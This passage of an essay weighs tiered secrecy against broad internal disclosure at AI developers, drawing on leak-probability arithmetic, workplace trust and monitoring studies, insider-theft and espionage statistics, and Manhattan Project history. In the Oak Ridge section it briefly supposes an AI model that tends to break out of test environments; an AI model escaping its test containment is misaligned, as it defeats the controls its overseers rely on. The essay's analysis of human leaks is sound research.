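Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People who could disclose something can share their evidence and reasoning first. They can also consider what it implies that all their colleagues decided against disclosure, and require a larger expected benefit before acting alone. Or they can defer to the law, an institution or a majority vote. A developer can use all of these remedies with the fifty people who already know, without telling another 950. Bostrom and colleagues warn, however, that sharing information may be impossible when the dispute is about whether to share it.

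They also discuss the awkward case of Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought this was wrong. Under a rule of conformity he would have kept quiet. They accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, perhaps because people were usually too deferential. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes this concession. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, disputes the common belief that the curse affects all agents, including rational ones who allow for it. These arguments don't change the number of leaks to expect from people who don't allow for the curse, but they do affect whether a developer should want p to be zero.

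### Why keeping fewer secrets might lower the rate

A company's policy may change p. Justice Potter Stewart made a version of this argument in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. He wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified," and that cynical or careless people then disregard the system while others manipulate it to protect or promote themselves. Stewart thought that effective security required as much disclosure as possible, because secrecy lasts only while it remains credible. He wrote that he "should suppose" this and gave no evidence for it.

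Congress later created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. The commission's 1997 report was unanimous. The *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* cited Stewart and concluded that "secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall". About three million officials and contractors could classify information, and the government had made an estimated 3.6 million new classification decisions in 1995. According to the commission, officials of unquestioned loyalty leaked almost routinely to win policy arguments. If that is right, a loyal workforce can still have a high p when it has stopped taking the rules seriously.

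This is a reasonable argument for keeping fewer secrets, which is different from telling more people each secret. A developer could follow Stewart's advice by no longer marking ordinary business plans as confidential and saving the label for things like working exploits. Staff might then take the label more seriously, even if only ten of them could see any given exploit.

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy supported need-to-know. Its *Overview* states that an unwanted disclosure becomes more likely as more people receive the information, which agrees with the basic calculation. It also quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok, who described a spiral in which secrecy grows to involve more people, opportunities to leak increase, and governments respond to the leaks with more secrecy. Together, these views favour tiered disclosure.

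### Where the assumptions fail

The basic model treats everyone as equally likely to leak, but a few people may account for most of the risk. Suppose that five employees in a thousand each have a 10 per cent chance of leaking and the rest have none. The average is 0.05 per cent, and the chance of a leak if everyone knows is 41 per cent, close to the 39 per cent in the table. But a randomly chosen group of fifty has about a 77 per cent chance of including none of the five. Restriction can therefore work well even if the company does not know who the risky people are.

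However, companies choose compartment members whose work requires the information, and these may be the people with the strongest opinions about it. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy noted that leaks often came from high in the chain of command, where a restricted list would normally begin. Employees outside the compartment may care less about the finding and know fewer people who want it. If the original fifty leak at 1 per cent and the other 950 at only 0.1 per cent, the chance of a leak is 77 per cent, which is below near certainty but almost twice the risk of telling the fifty alone.

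The assumption of independence is even more doubtful. Grimes's later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* also treats leaks as independent events. But employees of one company share grievances, and an unpopular dismissal or a safety warning that management ignores could make hundreds of them more willing to leak in the same month. If a thousand employees never leak in nine years out of ten, but have a leak rate of 0.5 per cent in the tenth, their average rate is 0.05 per cent a year. The chance of at least one leak then averages about 10 per cent a year, well below the 39 per cent that independence would give. In the bad year, however, a leak is almost certain and the company should expect about five, so avoiding that year matters more than reducing the average rate.

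Grimes recognised that policy could cause a shared grievance. He thought that a conspiracy that rapidly got rid of members would probably create panic and disunity, raising p among those who remained. Shrinking a list of informed people is much milder, but a developer that suddenly cuts off hundreds of employees may still change how the rest feel, and those it cuts off still know what they have already learned.

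The formula leaves out that leakers are easier to trace in a small group. Members of a group of fifty know that investigators would have only fifty suspects after a leak, while a leaker in a group of a thousand can reasonably hope to remain anonymous. The leak rate per person may therefore rise with group size, which would offset some of any reduction in leaks that broad disclosure achieves through trust.

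The formula also gives every leak the same weight. Suppose the instructions for an exploit would cause 100 units of harm if they got out, and the news that the exploit exists would cause 1. If fifty people have the instructions and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the expected harm is about 40 units a year. Telling another 950 people only that the exploit exists makes some leak nearly certain, but adds at most 1 unit. Giving all thousand people the instructions raises the expected harm to about 100. A developer that only counted leaks would see little difference between the last two policies.

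### How far disclosure would have to lower the rate

The break-even condition is hard to meet at the size of a real company. If Anthropic extended its unredacted risk reports from the guaranteed minimum of 200 readers to its whole staff of about 2,500, the audience would grow 12.5 times. Each reader's chance of leaking, p, would then have to fall to about 8 per cent of its previous level to keep the overall risk of a leak the same.

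Disclosure does little to prevent leaks caused by carelessness, bribery or threats. If these causes account for a tenth of p and stay the same, removing every grievance can cut p tenfold at most. A twentyfold cut would require disclosure to remove the motives behind at least 95 per cent of the original risk.

None of these models shows how much p falls when a company tells more people. That has to be estimated from evidence about how people behave, and the fall would have to be large to offset the larger number of people who could leak. If openness made each employee half as likely to leak, a company could tell twice as many of them without increasing the risk.

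## Experiments and surveys on trust, control and keeping secrets

Supporters of broad disclosure expect employees to guard a secret better when their employer has trusted them with it. Testing this directly would mean having some companies tell many people a dangerous secret and others tell only a few, then counting the leaks. No company is likely to agree to that. Economists and psychologists have instead measured behavior that is easier to observe, such as how generously people treat someone who distrusts them, or how often employees break rules at work.

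Arguments about trust often mix up three policies: keeping a finding from some staff, recording what staff open and where they send it, and explaining why a rule exists. A company can adopt any of these without the others. A developer that tells all its staff about an exploit may still log everyone who opens the file, and one that tells only ten people may explain to the rest why it has kept the details back. Evidence that employees hate having their screens recorded therefore doesn't show that they object to need-to-know restrictions.

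### A game about distrust

The best-known experiment is a game between a principal, who stands in for an employer, and an agent, who stands in for a worker. In Kosfeld and Falk's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the principal can either leave the agent free or set a minimum contribution. A replication, also called *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner and Ziegelmeyer, 2007), describes the version with a medium minimum. The agent starts with 120 units of experimental money and decides how much to give the principal, who receives two units for each unit given. Before the agent decides, the principal may require a transfer of at least 10 units.

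An agent who cared only about money would give nothing when left free and 10 units under control, so the minimum would earn the principal 20 units, since each unit given is doubled. But most of Kosfeld and Falk's agents gave less when the principal controlled them, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. If an agent who would have given 40 units gives 20 instead, the principal loses 40 units, which cancels the gain from two selfish agents. The principal's earnings did not steadily rise or fall as the minimum got stricter, presumably because a low minimum offends people without securing much, while a high one secures enough to make up for the offence.

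Later attempts to repeat the experiment produced weaker results. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer found hidden costs but called their replication unsuccessful. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, ran three repetitions with 364 subjects and found mainly small hidden costs, which they said largely conflicted with the original results. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, reported four repetitions with 476 students and confirmed that hidden costs exist, but found them usually too small to undermine the benefits of control. These papers come from one small group and probably share much of their data, so they shouldn't count as several independent failures to replicate.

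Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked their students about imaginary situations at work. The answers resembled those in the original study, even though the students' behaviour in the game did not. The researchers then ran the game with another 228 people for a flat fee, so that nobody's choices affected anyone's pay. This time the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits of control. People seem to act on resentment more readily when no money is at stake. An employee who leaks usually risks a job, so surveys about distrust may exaggerate what employees would do.

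The game differs greatly from a leak in other respects. It measures how much money students give, and nobody in it has a secret to keep. The compulsory transfer is also a weak control, since it leaves the agent free to allocate about 110 of the 120 units. Need-to-know is much stronger, because an employee who has never learned how an exploit works can't leak it, however insulted she feels. She could still leak other things she knows.

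### Access rules and the duty to keep a secret

In *Should I Keep a Secret?*, Hannah (2005) interviewed 111 employees of two high-tech companies about trade secrets. He distinguished access restrictions, which limit who can reach a secret, from handling procedures, which govern how people treat the secrets they work with. He compared how familiar employees were with each kind of rule to how strongly they felt obliged to protect the secrets.

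Employees who knew more about the access restrictions felt less obliged to keep secrets, while those who knew more about the handling procedures felt more obliged. Both relationships varied with how strictly employees thought the company enforced the rules.

Of the research on trust and secrecy, *Should I Keep a Secret?* is probably the most encouraging for supporters of broad disclosure. Denying people access may suggest distrust, whereas telling them how to protect a secret suggests that the company is relying on them. But a link between knowing the rules and feeling responsible could also arise because people who work with secrets every day have to learn the handling procedures and may feel responsible because of their jobs, whatever the rules are. Knowing about a restriction is also different from being excluded by it, since people with access may know the access rules better than anyone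 without it.

A developer could not predict the number of leaks even from a large difference in felt obligation. Fear of dismissal may keep employees quiet when they feel little duty to their employer, and people may say too much at a conference despite a strong sense of duty. Trade secrets also differ from dangerous findings, because keeping them mainly protects a company's profits. An engineer who has lost all loyalty to an AI developer might still keep a dangerous finding secret to avoid helping anyone build a weapon.

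Hannah (2007) interviewed 111 employees of two high-tech companies to study how people who have changed jobs decide whether to share a former employer's secrets with new colleagues. According to the theory he drew from the interviews, they first ask whether the information is a trade secret, partly by considering whether it is part of their own knowledge. A researcher who has used a short algorithmic insight for two years could easily mistake it for their own knowledge, and loyalty does little to prevent that mistake.

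Employees also break confidentiality rules to do their jobs. Hannah and Robertson (2015), in *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?*, found that staff at two high-tech companies often did so when the rules disrupted their work. *The hazards of Confidential Information rules in the workplace* (Beedie School of Business, 2015), a summary of the research by Hannah's business school at Simon Fraser University, describes rules that slowed people down, rules that cut them off from contacts they normally exchanged information with, and rules that stopped them from being the sort of professional they thought they were. Hannah's example of the last kind was Apple, which had reportedly forbidden engineers to take prototypes off campus, so that they felt unable to test their products properly.

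Employees responded by taking shortcuts, helping one another get round the rules, or sharing selected information with outside contacts. Such sharing is a leak if the employer has not authorised it, but these employees did it because they were trying to work well, not because they were angry or disloyal.

Strict rules can therefore cause some leaks, but telling more staff is a poor remedy. The employees who passed on selected details already had the information, and the rules that hindered their work were meant to protect it. A developer that gave a thousand people the details of an exploit would have to impose similar rules on all of them or have no such rules. It would do better to write rules that let people work, as OpenAI seems to have done when it relaxed its all-or-nothing tents.

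### Monitoring

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 American employees for *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This could be because employers monitor badly behaved staff, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those who expected surveillance cheated more.

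The researchers think surveillance weakens people's sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the authority running the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. Similarly, an employee at a company that logs every file might come to see security as the job of whoever reads the logs. Fair treatment reduced the effect. Monitored participants cheated less when the experimenter was respectful and paid the promised reward.

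Thiel and colleagues published the academic version as *Stripped of agency* (2023). Thiel told BRINK News that the misconduct they studied ranges from sabotage and theft to being late for work. A policy that affects lateness may not affect leaks, which are far rarer and can end a career.

There is also evidence that monitoring can deter misconduct. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a field experiment with 768 employees of an American telemarketing company, who phoned people for donations. The company changed the number of bad calls it reported to them, to make its monitoring look weaker than it was. Cheating went up, although a substantial number of callers did not cheat more. Thiel and colleagues themselves accept that monitoring can deter some kinds of misconduct, such as theft by restaurant workers.

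*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes another experiment, which measured theft directly. Researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some students' work for mistakes. The checks improved the work only when the penalties were harsh, and made students much less punctual either way. About 10 per cent of the students stole, whether or not the researchers checked their work.

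This is useful because theft resembles leaking more than slow work does. The researchers thought the students were retaliating for being distrusted. If so, the students did it by turning up late, which was easy and fairly safe. Staff at an AI developer who resent security rules could likewise miss meetings more often than they call reporters. However, this is only one experiment, on students in a temporary job, and the theft had nothing to do with secrets.

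The studies are easier to reconcile if the effect of monitoring depends on what is monitored. Watching for one specific act, with a real penalty, can deter it, while general surveillance may make people careless or spiteful in other ways. For an AI developer, this favours logging access to a few dangerous files over recording everything employees do.

A company that tells 2,500 people a secret and wants to be able to trace a leak has to monitor all of them, whereas a company that tells only a small group can concentrate on that group. Telling more staff may therefore mean more surveillance, and staff might not see being told a secret and then monitored as a sign of trust.

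### Explaining why a rule exists

*An Academic Confirms What We Suspected about Trade Secrets* (2006), a post on the legal blog Womble Trade Secrets, reports Hannah's conclusion that employees frequently disclose information because nobody has told them clearly what is secret. They had been briefed only once, during orientation. The bloggers recommended a reminder at least once a quarter. Hannah also suggested reminding departing employees of their obligations, and writing to the new employers of those who left on bad terms.

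A reminder works only if people take the rule seriously. *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret*, a strategy+business summary of research, reports that employees tend to see secrecy procedures as confusing, invasive or heavy-handed. The researchers advised managers to present secrecy as just as central to the company as safety or ethics. Hannah and Robertson likewise recommended properly explaining why confidentiality rules exist. The advice is sensible, but neither group measured how many leaks it would prevent.

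Thiel and colleagues cite a survey which found that explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring could raise employees' acceptance of it by about 70 per cent. However, people who accept a rule do not always follow it.

A developer can explain a rule without revealing what the rule protects. For example, it can tell all staff that a compartment contains working exploits for software that hospitals use, that the software's maintainers haven't yet fixed the flaws, and that access will widen once they have. Anthropic did something similar in July 2026 when it published its reasons for no longer giving all regular staff the unredacted risk reports. If an explanation produces most of the goodwill, the company gets it without increasing the number of people who could leak the details.

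Like a redacted report, such an explanation may not persuade employees who already distrust management, because they can't check it. They have more information to judge by if the company also tells them what the finding implies and how the company plans to respond.

### Support from the employer

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which does research for the US Defense Department, has studied whether treating employees well reduces harm by insiders. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) focuses on *perceived organisational support*, the extent to which employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

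The researchers first examined three high-profile insider incidents and found that perceived support was low in them, though not necessarily extremely low. They then surveyed people responsible for insider-threat programmes. Organisations with more perceived support had less deliberate misbehaviour by insiders, and the relationship with fairness was somewhat weaker. According to Carnegie Mellon University's slides on the research (2017), 23 of about 90 organisations replied, and the slope was −1.04, meaning that where the support score was one point higher, the score for the frequency of misbehaviour was about one point lower.

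The survey measured this effect in points on a scale, not in numbers of incidents. The respondents ran security programmes, so they were estimating how supported other employees felt. A respondent who thought well of the organisation might have rated it highly on both questions. Serious incidents can also damage morale, which would produce the same relationship with cause and effect reversed. Moore and colleagues called the work exploratory and said they could not generalise the result to other organisations. They also built a simulation in which positive incentives reduced incidents, but it relied on assumptions they described as "simple (but arguable)".

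*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, which contains the institute's later advice, recommends fair pay, flexible work, help with personal problems, constructive supervision and honest communication, alongside the usual security controls. Honest communication here means clear expectations, regular feedback and mentoring, not telling employees about sensitive work outside their jobs, so a developer could follow all of this advice without loosening its limits on who can see what.

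### The effects compared with the break-even rate

Extending Anthropic's unredacted reports to all its staff increases the expected number of leaks unless each reader's chance of leaking falls by about 92 per cent. None of the measured effects is close to that size. The experiment that measured theft found no change, and in the repetitions of the control game, the harm from distrust was usually smaller than the benefits of control. Even if the 70 per cent rise in acceptance of monitoring meant 70 per cent fewer leaks per reader, a company could tell only about three times as many people without increasing leaks.

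Ordinary rule-breaking is too common to be a good measure of leaking. Clay Posey, who studies information systems, asked more than 330 remote workers to report their own behaviour over two weeks. According to *Why Workers Violate Cybersecurity Policies*, by the security company Tanium, 67 per cent failed to follow a security policy at least once, and 18 per cent of the violations were meant to help a colleague. Even if one employee in a hundred leaked a secret each year, nearly all the people who broke a rule in those two weeks would leak nothing that year. A kinder policy might greatly reduce everyday violations without affecting the few people who leak.

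A more recent study by researchers at the University at Buffalo (2026) examined how much money it would take for insiders to share protected health information in breach of US privacy law. People with higher incomes usually required much more. The sums were presumably answers to hypothetical offers, and medical records differ from exploits, but the result suggests that a small bribe is less likely to work on well-paid AI researchers. It gives no reason to think that telling them more secrets would increase the payment they would require.

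All of this research also leaves out employees who believe that management is hiding a danger. Retaliation and ignored warnings may matter much more to them than a minimum transfer or a monitored screen, and trust could affect them more than it affects students in a laboratory.

Studies of this size also could not have detected the necessary effect, even if they had measured leaks. Suppose that 1 per cent of employees normally leak in a year and that trust reduces the rate to 0.08 per cent. With 100 people in each half of an experiment, as in the one by Thiel and colleagues, a researcher would expect one leak in a year from the distrusted half, with more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none. With 1,000 people in each half, the researcher would expect ten leaks from the distrusted half and about one from the trusted half.

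## Statistics on insiders who stole or leaked secrets

Collections of real cases describe people who stole or leaked something important, or tried to, whereas laboratory studies have to infer serious misconduct from minor misbehaviour. Two American collections are especially useful. The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute collects cases of employees who harmed their organisations, including many who stole commercial secrets. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research group in the US Defense Department, records cases of Americans who spied against their own country.

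### Thieves usually had access

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analysed 48 thefts from the CERT collection, all prosecuted in the United States. Almost three-quarters of the thieves had authorised access to what they stole. In 79 per cent of cases the material came from the thief's own area of work, and in 48 per cent the thief had helped to develop it. 56 per cent of the thieves took something within a month of leaving, and 65 per cent had already accepted another job or started a competing business.

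The researchers found two patterns. An *Entitled Independent* acts mostly alone and feels that the work belongs to the person who did it. More than a third of these people took the material with no particular plan, in case it was ever useful. An *Ambitious Leader* recruits others to steal for a larger purpose. For example, a department head at a securities firm had his staff collect documents for a competitor, then sent in everyone's resignation over a weekend. All 12 thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or company also fit this second pattern.

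| | Entitled Independent | Ambitious Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 27 | 21 |
| Showed dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% |
| Stole from own area of work | 74% | 86% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Stole within a month of leaving | 52% | 62% |
| Deceived the employer about the theft | 22% | 43% |

Need-to-know rules would probably have given most of these thieves access, because they were working on the material they stole, so these figures are weaker evidence for narrower access than they seem. Such rules protect a secret mainly by keeping everyone else out, and we can't tell from a collection of thefts how many others the rules prevented.

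Compartments can do more against people who still need access to some of what they want to steal. In 52 per cent of the Ambitious Leader cases, the main insider was authorised to see only part of the target and had to find a way to get the rest. A few weeks before she left the country with company documents, one woman asked her supervisor for a place on a special project, which gave her access to highly sensitive information. Requests like this, and attempts to recruit colleagues, give an employer more chances to notice a theft. Some would-be thieves presumably give up when they realise they would need help, but the collection doesn't include them.

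Access also mattered in most of the espionage cases. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people from PERSEREC's records. Sixty-two of them had no security clearance when they began spying, but 21 of these had an accomplice with access to classified information, and ten relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see. Only five stole classified material without either advantage. Most of the rest passed on unclassified information.

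The ten insiders who relied on memory show why broad disclosure is hard to reverse. A former employee can still remember a short algorithmic insight after the developer closes their account.

### Money, loyalty and resentment

Herbig divided the spies into three groups according to when they began, and identified each person's main motive.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
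|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States. "Disgruntlement" means resentment or disappointment, usually about treatment at work. Disgruntlement was the main motive for only 27 of the 209 people, though it played some part for 59, or 28 per cent.

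The researchers interviewed no one and had to judge motives from published sources. Herbig calls these judgements subjective and warns that spies tend to describe their own motives favourably once caught. For example, someone who sold secrets for money may well prefer to say they did it because their boss was unfair.

Some of the changes over time probably reflect what the government chose to prosecute. The share who committed traditional espionage, passing protected national security information to a foreign government, fell from 95 per cent in the 1980s group to 78 per cent in the latest one, as the authorities increasingly treated leaks, illegal exports and theft of trade secrets as espionage. Herbig's reasons for the rise in divided loyalties include this broader definition, easier travel and communication, and more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs.

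Resentment seems to matter more in sabotage than in theft. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study of computer sabotage in which 92 per cent of attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or demotion. Only 23 per cent of the thieves studied by Moore and colleagues showed signs of dissatisfaction. The two measures differ, since an employee can lose a promotion without complaining, but the gap makes sense because saboteurs often intend to hurt their employer, while thieves can also benefit from a stolen design.

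Dissatisfied thieves were typically unhappy because their employer had refused them a raise, a promotion or a move, or because they feared losing their jobs. Moore and colleagues don't mention anyone who stole because they resented not being told a secret.

### The critical path

In 2015, Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, described how an employee may gradually become dangerous. Their *critical path* has four elements, which tend to accumulate in roughly this order:

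1. **Personal predispositions**, such as a serious psychiatric problem, a history of breaking rules or contacts with a hostile group.
2. **Stress**, which may come from work, money or family life.
3. **Concerning behaviour**, such as arguments with colleagues, security violations or unreported foreign travel.
4. **A poor response by the organisation**, which may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or dismiss the person abruptly.

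Few employees have all four, and good management or other circumstances can take someone off the path before they do any harm.

Employers have the most direct control over the fourth element. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' communications and hacked the company several years later. He said that security staff had humiliated him when they confronted him. Employers can also make the opposite mistake and leave access in place. After Chelsea Manning had a violent episode, the US Army took away her weapon but not her access to secrets. She had already leaked classified files to WikiLeaks by then.

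This supports treating people decently during disputes and dismissals. It also supports reviewing the access of an employee in serious trouble, though suddenly losing access could feel like a punishment.

The critical path explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. Shaw and Sellers admit that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established". In research they cite, 80 per cent of offenders had already come to their employer's attention for behaviour such as lateness, arguments or security violations, but many honest people are late or argue too. Suppose that ten employees in 10,000 are thieves, and that 80 per cent of the thieves and 10 per cent of the others behave this way. A company that investigated everyone who did so would examine about 1,000 honest people to find eight thieves.

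### Too much trust and missed warnings

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear sites but drew on cases from banks, armies and intelligence agencies. They warn that organisations with carefully selected staff often praise their employees' loyalty so much that managers come to think betrayal happens only elsewhere. Managers may also assume that people they like are trustworthy. In 1984, after India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused for political reasons, and two of the guards, one of them a personal favourite, killed her.

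An AI developer that hires people for their belief in its mission could easily make the same mistake. Trust may still be valuable, but a company shouldn't treat its staff's apparent loyalty as evidence that nobody will leak.

Secrecy can also hide warnings. Before Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, investigators had intercepted his emails to a suspected terrorist. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force each thought the other was monitoring his messages, and nobody interviewed him or his colleagues. Bunn and Sagan partly blame this failure on the restricted flow of information common in compartmentalised security organisations. This is a good reason for security officers to share what they know about a worrying colleague, but not to tell all staff how an exploit works.

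The guide also describes a Russian nuclear institute where two radiation detectors monitored the corridor to a vault of weapons-grade material. Staff turned off the more sensitive one every Thursday because work in the next building set off false alarms. Every insider knew this, so a thief among them would have known which day to choose. If an AI developer's dangerous finding is a flaw in its own security, telling all staff before fixing it would likewise show a dishonest employee how to steal or leak secrets.

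### Fair treatment or narrower access

Because some insider thieves are disgruntled and some have valid access, a developer has reason to treat staff fairly and to give fewer people access, and it can usually do both. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to action, rewards for good work and dealing with bullying bosses, all of which are compatible with limiting access to those who need to know.

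Fair treatment alone would not make up for telling many more people. Moore and colleagues found signs of dissatisfaction in 23 per cent of thefts. If fair treatment had prevented all of these, a company could tell only about 1.3 times as many people at the same risk. If it had prevented every espionage case in which resentment played any part, the company could tell about 1.4 times as many. Giving all Anthropic staff the unredacted risk reports would multiply the number of readers by 12.5, far more than either estimate.

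These calculations may underestimate how much openness reduces leaks to the press. Only seven of the 209 people Herbig studied faced prosecution for leaks, and five of those gave information to journalists or a blogger. Herbig says that leakers often want to change a policy or achieve a personal goal, which they can't do while the information stays secret. Openness might well satisfy some of them, but it would do little to stop someone who steals secrets to get a better job.

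### The cases nobody counts

Both collections leave out people who were never caught, and for leaks that gap is large. Herbig reports that the US Justice Department received 153 referrals about leaks between 2005 and 2009. It opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, but none of these cases led to an indictment.

By a rough calculation, counting leak referrals instead of known offenders makes the rate about 20 times higher. In Herbig's latest group, 37 people had a clearance when they began, or about 1.4 a year. If about three million people had access to classified information, as the number who could classify it in the 1990s suggests, that is roughly one known offender a year for every two million people. The leak referrals alone came to about 31 a year, or one for every 100,000 people. Neither figure is a per-person leak rate for a particular secret, since each person may know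 many secrets, and the referrals leave out leaks that nobody reported.

The missing cases probably differ from the known ones. Employers in the CERT cases sometimes discovered a theft when a competing product appeared or a former colleague demonstrated stolen software at a trade show. A spoken secret leaves much less evidence. CERT also counts a case as theft only if someone misused access to networks, systems or data on purpose, so it excludes careless talk.

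Neither collection has a comparison group of honest employees. If 23 per cent of honest colleagues were also visibly dissatisfied, dissatisfaction would not help predict who was likely to steal. The figures on access have the same problem. Staff with access to a secret who committed three-quarters of the thefts would each be 27 times as likely to steal it as a colleague without access if they made up a tenth of the company, but no more likely if they made up three-quarters of it. Moore and colleagues accept that nobody can confidently generalise their findings to other thefts.

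Few records show how many people knew a secret before it got out. Herbig gives one exception, a CIA analysis of North Korea that went to 95 named analysts in June 2009. A reporter published its main points the same day, and the government later charged one of the 95. The case is on record only because the report leaked, so it can't show how often similar reports stay secret. To measure that, researchers would need reader lists for both leaked and unleaked secrets. AI developers with formal compartments already keep such lists.

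## Case histories from nuclear weapons and intelligence work

Government inquiries into major leaks usually establish who had access to the secret and why, which statistics on insiders rarely do. However, governments hold these inquiries only after a disaster, so the cases, like the statistics, lack a comparison group and are better evidence of how secrets leak than of how often they leak.

### Compartments and the colloquium in the Manhattan Project

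About half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, kept most of them from knowing what they were making. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed for their jobs and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

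Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, wanted his scientists to talk to each other. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes Oppenheimer's June 1943 memo on sharing information as an attempt at a middle ground between open exchange and Groves's compartmentalization. According to a history of the laboratory's security published by the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, group leaders could show people specific pieces of information, and division leaders could recommend wider access for anyone with the right clearance. The library also kept a list of who could read which secret documents.

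Los Alamos also held a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed technical problems. Groves complained that the scientists talked too much about the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer answered that the meetings were good for morale. The two men agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from other sites, although Los Alamos badly needed both.

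At the Los Alamos colloquium, Oppenheimer told his scientists a great deal because they had to solve problems together. The colloquium was much more open than the rest of the Manhattan Project, but the laboratory told many of its other workers very little. People who want companies to be more open sometimes cite the colloquium as a model, though it is not an example of broad internal disclosure.

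### What Feynman's staff gained from an explanation

In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls taking over a group that used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. The army had picked clever young men with engineering ability, sent them to Los Alamos and told them nothing. They punched in numbers they didn't understand and finished three problems in nine months.

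Oppenheimer got special permission from the security office for Feynman to tell the men what the numbers meant. They were excited to learn that they were helping to fight the war. They invented better methods, worked at night without supervision and finished nine problems in three months, which Feynman calls "nearly ten times as fast" as before.

He attributes the improvement entirely to the explanation, but his story includes other reasons for it. The group's previous head had stopped supervising it because he was busy making a machine print tables of arctangents, so the men also got a more attentive boss. They learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once, using cards of different colours. Later in the memoir, a colleague puts their output at nearly two problems a month, which would be about six times the original rate. Still, people plausibly do better work when they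 know what it is for.

Feynman's story is about how fast his staff worked and gives no evidence about leaks. They needed the explanation to do their jobs well, so a sensible need-to-know rule would have allowed it from the start.

His other story is about safety. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project separated the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary form, and most of the staff did not know why. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution. They told him they would handle the purified material in the same way. The army had worked out that the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb, but it did not know that a far smaller amount can start a lethal reaction in water, which slows neutrons down.

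Oppenheimer sent Feynman to fix this. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them, but agreed to let him explain it after Feynman said nobody could follow the rules without understanding them. Feynman then explained how neutrons behave and how to keep the material apart. The staff set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

Compartments had hidden a danger from the people exposed to it, and the army officers who maintained the compartments didn't know about it either. An AI developer could make the same mistake by not telling the engineers who run its tests that a model tends to break out of test environments. But Feynman explained the danger to people who could do something about it, so his experience doesn't show that Oak Ridge's cooks and bus drivers should have been told too.

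### Spies at the open laboratory and the closed one

*Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that the security service at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read the mail but caught none of the laboratory's spies. Three of them became well known after the war: Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British scientific mission; Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he decided to help the Soviet Union; and David Greenglass, an army machinist who worked on parts for the explosives that set off the bomb. In 2019, historians identified a fourth, an army engineer called Oscar Seborer.

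Wellerstein thinks that Fuchs, a committed communist, spied purely out of ideology, and that ego may also have influenced Hall. Hall said many years later that he had wanted to preserve a balance of power, but Wellerstein is a little suspicious of an explanation given so long afterwards. Neither man seems to have spied because the laboratory withheld information from him.

Fuchs was also well liked, and he seems to have valued his colleagues' trust even though he betrayed it. Feynman borrowed his car, not knowing that Fuchs used it to take secrets to Santa Fe. In his confession, Fuchs said he had divided his mind into "two separate compartments", one for his friendships and one for spying.

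Narrower access would not have completely stopped Fuchs, Hall or Greenglass from leaking, because each worked on something the Soviet Union wanted. The colloquium may have helped Fuchs and Hall understand how the parts of the project fitted together. Greenglass, a machinist, was probably excluded from it, but he could still describe what he saw in the workshop.

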